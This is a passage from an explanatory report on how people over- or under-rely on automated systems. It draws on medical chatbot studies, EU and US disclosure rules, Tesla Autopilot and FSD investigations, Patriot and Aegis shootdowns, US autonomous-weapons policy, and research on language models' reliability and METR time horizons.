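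A manager choosing a programming assistant could still learn something from a large difference between two models on such a test. A difference of two or three points is weak evidence, and neither score is an estimate of how often the assistant will succeed on the company's own code. Problems from that code, which no developer has trained on, would be a better guide. (Tests that measure how long a task an AI system can complete raise further problems, covered in the section on language models and agents.)

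### When a system does well alone and badly with people

People may still get poor results from an AI system even when the test is sound and its cases are similar to those met in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a short medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

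Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

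| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action | With people: mentioned a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 35 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 45 percent. People without a model chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

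The models raised a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the user added more later. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final lists. On average the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34 percent of which were correct. Participants' final lists were 39 percent correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating right suggestions from wrong ones.

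Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

When tested alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming medical conditions, but it mentioned relevant ones most often in conversation. The differences in conversation could be due to chance, but a hospital that chose a model by its score when tested alone could not have been sure of getting the best one for its patients.

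Ordinary tests gave little warning of these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model got more than 80 percent of the questions right, while people using it for the matching scenario were right less than 20 percent of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which did better than real people and varied much less. For most scenarios, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle to choose an action, and didn't predict where they would struggle to name conditions.

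The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. A response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also role-playing for a small payment, without real symptoms or the fear that might make someone describe them more carefully. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

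### Legal duties to disclose performance

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on most of these points for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include results for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no minimum percentage. The provider must declare the level and how it was measured.

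Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since in the experiment by Li and colleagues, most people who were warned about an overconfident system noticed the problem but gained little accuracy. None of the three articles expressly requires the provider to measure how well people make decisions when using the system.

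The instructions can also restrict use, because Article 26 obliges organisations that use a high-risk system to follow them. A hospital would not be allowed to use the software on portable images if the instructions excluded them, but could decide for itself if the provider only reported lower accuracy on those images.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for many systems, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

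A 2024 US federal health technology rule covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health records software. Since January 2025, these developers have had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, unsuitable uses and measures of its validity. A developer with no results from outside data may simply state that none are available. A hospital reading such a statement would at least have known that these results were missing, which mattered with Epic's first sepsis model.

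In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, which it called model cards. They remain in force unless a final rule removes them.

A separate American law exempts some decision software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the X-ray software would still need FDA authorisation, but its public summary might leave out most of what the doctor wants to know.

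### Testing the person and the system together

A test of the software alone measures p(c), its accuracy in operating condition c. The hospital wants to know how often its doctors will be right when they use the software, and whether that is better than h(c), their accuracy without it. For yes-or-no decisions, a simple formula shows how much information is missing:

accuracy together = B + a × S + b × D

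B is the share of images that both the doctor and the software would get right alone, S the share that only the software would get right, and D the share that only the doctor would. The fraction of images in S on which the doctor ends up with the right answer is a, and b is the same fraction of the images in D. The formula assumes that she keeps an answer when the software agrees with it. A test of the software alone gives only B + S.

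Suppose four hospitals buy the same image-reading software. The software is right on 90 percent of images, and doctors working without it are right on 84 percent. Both are right on 76 percent of images, only the software is right on 14 percent, and only the doctors are right on 8 percent.

| How doctors use the software | a | b | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare its marks carefully with the image | 0.85 | 0.75 | 94% |
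| Always follow it | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Dismiss most of its advice after many false alarms | 0.2 | 0.9 | 86% |
| Often follow it in the wrong cases | 0.4 | 0.2 | 83% |

All four hospitals could read the same accurate report, but the last would be better off without the software. A better test of the software alone wouldn't reveal this, because a and b depend on the doctors, their workload and how the software presents its output.

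Even this formula assumes that the software receives the same input in use as in the test. That is reasonable for software that reads X-rays but not for a chatbot, whose users decide what to tell it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models' own performance fell because of what people typed, a loss that only a test with real users can measure.

A hospital deciding on a restriction needs separate results from such tests for each condition. The Swedish breast screening trial described earlier compared complete workflows, so its results are more useful to a screening programme than the system's accuracy on stored images.

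Such tests need many cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 84 to 86 percent, a hospital would need about 5,000 images in each group, assuming each reading is independent. Detecting a difference between 70 and 80 percent would take about 300 in each group. For a condition that appears in one of every 200 images, even 300 cases could take years to collect. The results may also stop applying after a software update or as staff get used to the system.

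A hospital can begin more cheaply by running the software on its own patients without showing doctors the output. This measures p(c) for the hospital's own machines and patients, and the output can't influence the diagnoses used to score it. If the software does worse than the doctors on portable images, the hospital has a reason not to use it on those images until a test shows that doctors can use it well. If the software does better, the hospital still has to find out whether doctors follow it in the right cases.

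## What accident investigations show about cars and missile defences

Carmakers and armed forces, like the hospital, must choose between telling people where a system is weak and keeping them from using it there. When they choose badly, governments investigate, often with data from the system. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the people in these investigations had lives at stake, and many had long experience with the system.

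### Where a driving system is meant to work

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as road type, speed range and weather. One system's domain might be divided highways without crossing traffic, by day or night, but not in heavy rain. A driver who has watched it handle thousands of miles of such highway has good evidence of how it performs there, but almost none of how it performs at a junction.

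The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, at Levels 1 and 2 the human is still driving, even when not steering or using the pedals. At Level 3 the car begins to take over but may prompt the driver to step in, and at Levels 4 and 5 it never needs to. The Tesla systems discussed here are Level 2, so the driver has to notice when the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for.

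A carmaker can state in the manual which conditions its driver-assistance system is designed for, or it can program the car to enforce them. The hands-free modes of General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise will activate only on highways that the companies have mapped, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road.

Such a block covers only what the map contains. BlueCruise's map had kept the system away from junctions but could not show stationary cars. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into BlueCruise after two night-time highway crashes killed three people. In both, a Ford using the system hit a stationary car.

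### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015. It holds the car's speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and a function called Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. According to the manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but a driver could switch it on almost anywhere with clear lane markings.

Drivers who knew the instructions did not always follow them. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in early 2016 and probably understood its limits better than nearly all customers. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and added that this was "not a recommended use".

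A few weeks later, in May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The truck was turning across a divided highway. Because the highway had junctions, the car was outside the domain described in its manual. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

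Kahn and colleagues write that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. The NTSB confirmed that the car had issued alerts, but concluded in 2017 that it could not determine why he was inattentive. It blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause, because the system had let him stop paying attention for so long, and on a road it wasn't meant for.

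The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It separately asked them for better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention, so that drivers would supervise the system properly wherever they used it.

In March 2019 another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Model 3, running on Autopilot, also hit a crossing truck. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, so he had not lost attention over a long period the way Bainbridge's operators did. Tesla told the NTSB that design limits of this kind don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use.

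This argument has some merit, because a driver can see roadworks or black ice that aren't on any map, and may have good reasons to want help on a straight, empty road with one junction in ten miles. But it assumes that the driver is watching the road and knows what the system can't handle, and the NTSB found that the drivers in both Florida crashes weren't watching.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, began a new investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and published its findings in April 2024. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 109 crashes, investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. According to Kahn and colleagues, the regulator concluded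 that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA described the underlying problem as a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In this report's terms, drivers trusted the system too much, and Tesla had neither reduced that trust nor limited where they could use the system.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. The update made alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. It could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but everyone else could still choose where to use it. The added checks imply that the software could tell controlled-access highways from other roads, so Tesla could probably have blocked Autosteer on the others.

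Owners received a written summary of the update but no training, and Kahn and colleagues found from owners' videos that the instructions were easy to ignore. In the month it published its findings, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and drivers could turn off parts of the remedy.

In 2025 a jury considered whether Tesla should have limited the roads on which drivers could use Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went straight through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chosen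 not to stop people using it elsewhere. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator.

The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one third to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Two California juries had found for the company in Autopilot cases in 2023. A verdict determines who must pay under one state's law, and is weak evidence about what blocking Autosteer on such roads would have prevented. In this crash, though, the case for blocking it is fairly strong. The car was approaching the end of a road, in a place Autosteer wasn't designed for, and a driver who knew that the car would not steer itself might have left the phone on the floor.

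### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla defends Autopilot by saying it makes driving safer overall. For the second quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.69 million miles when its drivers were using Autopilot and one per 963,000 miles when they were not. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles.

These figures come from different kinds of driving. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it. Suppose a car crashes 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on.

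| | Miles on highways | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 95% | 0.24 | 4.2 million |
| System off | 30% | 0.76 | 1.3 million |

The system would appear to make the car more than three times as safe. Drivers also switch the system off in fog or where lane markings disappear, so the hardest miles end up in the comparison group. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes older cars with fewer safety features and counts crashes reported to the police, while Tesla counts those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other driving in Teslas disappeared once he adjusted for road type.

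When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, it reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. A consultancy, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records from before the installation. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. Those cars may not have been typical, so the rise is also weak evidence of Autosteer's effect, but the analysis removed the support for NHTSA's claim.

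Autopilot may still make highway driving safer. Finding out would require crash rates for the same cars on the same roads with and without it. Even a large benefit on highways would not be a reason to allow Autopilot on roads with junctions, because blocking it there would not reduce that benefit. Tesla's overall figure has the same weakness as the overall test result for the X-ray software.

### When the car has to notice that it can't see

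A car can identify the road it is on from a satellite signal and a map. Weather and light are harder for it to assess, as an inquiry into Tesla's other driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), shows. FSD can steer through city streets and turn at junctions, but despite its name it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and at about the same time added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver.

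NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall or the closing of a case. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

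By then the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that the software had not detected common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The regulator also reviewed crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 29 metres a second, so a warning two seconds before impact leaves the driver less than 60 metres to look up, understand the problem and brake.

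Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on a better detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Electrek takes this as an admission that the update would not have helped in most of them. This figure doesn't measure how often the detector works. A detector that caught 99 percent of dangerous glare could produce the same nine cases, because when the software notices glare in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate.

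The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

As part of its continuing inquiry, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on July 2, 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing Electrek. The requests cover material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", 15 marketing claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until August 12 to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

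An investigation at this stage isn't a finding that FSD is defective. On the same day as the requests, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

If Tesla had blocked FSD in poor visibility instead of warning about it, the block would have depended on the same detector, so any glare the detector missed would have triggered neither a warning nor a block. An X-ray file records which machine took the image, but FSD has to detect a camera problem from the camera's own images, which are poor evidence when the camera is dazzled.

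A second source of information, such as radar or a rain sensor, would help because it doesn't fail under the same conditions as a camera. For glare, the car could work out the sun's position from the date, the time and its heading, and switch FSD off, or prevent it from starting, whenever the sun is low and straight ahead. However, this would also stop people using FSD on many cloudy evenings when the cameras work well. The car would also have to switch FSD off well before the glare, to avoid a sudden handover.

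### Patriot

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its software tracks objects in the air and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires at a threat unless an operator stops it.

Patriot crews in the Gulf War received a warning they couldn't use. On February 25, 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a rounding error in the system's clock that grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the error had shifted the radar's search area by almost 700 metres. Four days before the attack, the Army's Patriot office had warned crews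 that "very long run times" could cause such a shift, but it hadn't told them how long was too long. Officials assumed that no one would run a battery for so long without a break.

Restarting the system took about a minute and reset the clock. Either a rule to restart it every eight hours or a timer in the software would have prevented this failure. A machine can measure its running time exactly, unlike the state of a camera in glare.

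In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot made the opposite error and targeted friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, damaging it but hurting nobody. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

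The British inquiry into the Tornado found several problems. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider air traffic picture that headquarters had. Patriot also identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio query that their equipment answers, and that exchange failed, probably because of faults at both ends. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

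The Army had seen these failures before. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe identification had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, the Board said, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, later wrote that tests had also shown the system misclassifying what it tracked, and that this information was never included in operators' training or their units' procedures. The Army therefore had the test results crews needed to calibrate their trust, but it taught them to trust the software.

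The Army tightened control after the Tornado shootdown, but the second shootdown exposed a gap in the safeguard. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The battery kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire immediately. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but didn't order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. People had relied on the standby setting to leave the decision to fire with a human, and they lost track of what the system would do when the setting changed.

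False alarms were also likely because real threats were rare, as collapsed lungs were in the X-ray example. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign's main phase and nine engagements of real ballistic missiles. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, roughly one per 20,000 flights, but those two made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. An operator told only that the system almost never misclassifies a friendly aircraft would badly underestimate the chance that the next alarm was false.

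### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry a comparable system called Aegis, which can also fire without a human order. Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to show how organizations can handle similar technology in opposite ways. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human.

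Scharre describes how Navy crews write and test rules for Aegis before a deployment. The rules set which kinds of object the system may engage and whether it needs a person's approval for each. Officers normally require their own approval and reserve fully automatic fire for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. A physical key can cut off firing altogether. Crews that write the rules themselves presumably have a better idea of what the system will do than crews that are given a finished system and trained to use it.

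The comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from policy. A Patriot battery may have only minutes or less to stop a ballistic missile, which leaves little time for discussion. Patriot batteries also operated beneath thousands of friendly flights in 2003, and an Army lieutenant a year out of training may have had to make a decision that a captain with two decades of service would make on a ship.

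Human control over Aegis didn't prevent its best-known disaster. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. Seven minutes later, the ship's crew shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data that Aegis had recorded. The system had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. One operator seems to have picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner flew on. The investigators concluded that the crew, under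 stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously made the evidence fit that expectation.

The captain acted on what his crew told him the system showed, so as far as he knew he was relying on its output, not rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the case as harm from a bias against automation. Even trust that perfectly matched the system's capability might not have saved the aircraft.

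The display contributed to the error. It showed altitude as a number, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling, so a crew member had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Fogarty's investigation led to recommendations for clearer displays. An arrow next to the altitude might have corrected the crew's critical mistake about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, even though it would not have shown how accurate Aegis was in general.

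### Accidents without the safe uses

Taken alone, the Patriot shootdowns support giving people more control, while the Vincennes shootdown supports heeding the machine. But no public figures show how often Patriot crews saw the software misclassify a friendly aircraft and held fire, or how often Aegis crews corrected a mistaken track. Without those counts, readers can't work out how often people improve on the system's decision, which a commander needs to know when choosing between automatic and semi-automatic mode.

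The evidence on cars has the same gap. The 211 avoidable collisions NHTSA identified show that drivers using Autopilot sometimes look away from the road for five seconds or more, but drivers without it do that too. The crashes alone can't show how many would have been prevented if Autopilot had been blocked on certain roads, because some of the same drivers would have been looking at their phones anyway.

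Investigators can usually say that an accident would not have happened without a particular fault, but in the Tornado case that is true of several faults. Better communications might have saved the aircraft even with the same software, and narrower criteria in the software might have saved it even with the communications still missing. It therefore makes no sense to attribute a percentage of the shootdown to overreliance. When a jury has to assign percentages of responsibility, as in the Benavides case, it is dividing blame rather than causation.

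Hindsight distorts judgements about what people should have done. Fogarty's investigators read the airliner's altitudes in order from a recording, knowing what had happened. The crew saw them one at a time, among many other tracks, during a gun battle. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the frigate USS Stark, with two missiles. The Stark's crew hadn't fired at the approaching aircraft, and 37 sailors died. After that, holding fire looked negligent, although it would have saved Flight 655.

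Investigations are most useful for explaining how a failure happened. Investigators could establish that the Patriot office sent a warning with no number in it, or that a standby setting hid an automatic mode, without knowing how many engagements went well. Such findings give an organization something to fix, but don't show how much the fix will help.

### The US rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on these systems is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, the directive doesn't ban such weapons. It requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use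 of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

The directive requires evidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. This requires an enforced operational design domain. The weapon has to detect that it has reached a limit, which is the same difficulty FSD has in glare. The directive also requires new tests when the way the system operates changes, including through machine learning.

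The directive also requires training and procedures that enable operators to understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do "in realistic operational conditions", and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The first requirement addresses Hawley's complaint about Patriot, and the second addresses the altitude readings on the Vincennes. But none of the requirements that the Congressional Research Service lists sets a standard for how well crews must tell the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones. The armed forces could meet all of them with good manuals and courses and still have crews who trust the system too much.

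Senior officials must also approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massive attack are exempt. This exemption probably covers Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles, so the strictest check does not apply to the weapons with the clearest record of such failures.

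The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year after that. It refers to the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems. Annual reviews could help keep the rules, and the training they require, up to date with software that changes far more often than a missile does.

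The revision may also change which systems the rules cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still read the definition as applying to drones and missiles, although the software that directs them increasingly chooses the targets. It recommends that the directive cover any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a committee vote in July, an early step towards a law.

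A program that only recommends targets would fall outside the CSIS definition as long as a person makes the final decision. That person would be in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, with about a minute to judge a classification on a screen and whatever training they had received on when to doubt it.

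## Language models and agents at work

People use the same language model for everything from recipes to computer code, so no manual can list the conditions in which it works, the way one can for a driving system. Users mostly have to judge for themselves which tasks to give it.

### Guessing where a model will fail

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report a 2023 field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The researchers call the limit of a model's ability a jagged frontier because two tasks can look equally hard to a person when the model can do only one of them.

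About half of the consultants developed and marketed an imaginary new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. The rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

On the shoe task, consultants worked faster and better with the model. On the brand task, 84.5 percent of consultants without the model reached the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those who had it and 60 percent of those who had it and a short training session on using it. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the average drop in correct answers as 19 percentage points.

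The training taught consultants how to get good results from GPT-4. It may have made them keener to use the model without helping them recognise tasks it couldn't do. Graders also gave higher quality marks to recommendations written with the model, even when those recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading one would have had little warning of the error.

One task chosen so that a model would fail can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. A current model would probably solve this one, but consultants would then have to learn the new model's limits.

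Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people form expectations of language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They told people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked whether it would get another one right. Across about 19,000 such judgements, people generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures often followed a different pattern. The researchers then predicted which questions people would give to each model. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for it than a weaker model did.

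For example, suppose there are 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones (the numbers are invented). People see the weaker model fail at hard tasks and stop using it for them, but the stronger model impresses them so much that they give it all 100.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 40 easy tasks | 38 | 38 |
| Right on the 60 hard tasks | 12 | 45 |
| Tasks people give it | 40 easy ones | All 100 |
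| Mistakes on those tasks | 2 | 17 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 36 | 66 |
| Score if a mistake costs 5 points | 28 | −2 |

Each right answer earns one point. The stronger model is at least as good on both kinds of task. It does harm only when mistakes carry a large penalty and people use it too widely.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models are dependable on easy tasks, using addition, anagrams, geography and other problems. Models from three families made fewer mistakes on problems that people found easy. But the researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which the models made no mistakes or people reliably noticed them. Newer versions also declined fewer questions than older ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

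Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies. Somewhat newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards they still believed the tools had cut their working time by 20 percent.

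METR said in February 2026 that newer tools probably speed programmers up. It couldn't tell by how much, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date, but the experiment still shows that experts can misjudge whether a system is helping them, even on familiar work and just after using it.

### Task length as an operating condition

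METR is better known for its time horizons, which measure how a model's success depends on the length of a task. Length is one of the few operating conditions that apply to almost any work an agent does. (An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.)

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the work by how long it takes people, not by how long the model runs.

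On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 percent time horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time a person needs, METR's curve implies

odds of success = (h / t)^k.

The odds of success on a 27-minute task are 4 to 1, which makes k about 0.58. So each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

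| Time a person needs | Success expected from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The curve falls slowly, so this model succeeds at some very long tasks and fails at some short ones. It fails one in ten seven-minute tasks, which resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in older models. A manager who read only the headline figure of almost five hours might expect the agent to be dependable on hour-long tasks, but it would fail more than a quarter of them.

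The manager could use the curve to decide which tasks the agent may do unsupervised. If she limited it to tasks of up to 27 minutes, she would expect it to succeed at least 80 percent of the time at each task length. But she would have to estimate a task's length before anyone had done it. METR's times also come mostly from skilled people who are new to the project. When METR compared such people with the programmers who maintained a project, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A job that takes her own staff half an hour might therefore count as several hours on METR's scale.

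METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. Real work often has neither, and an agent may do worse at it. The time horizon doesn't show how often people fail, because METR bases its human times on successful attempts. The manager would still need her own staff's success rate, h(c), to decide who should do a task.

The estimates are uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model on an enlarged set of tasks. In March it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

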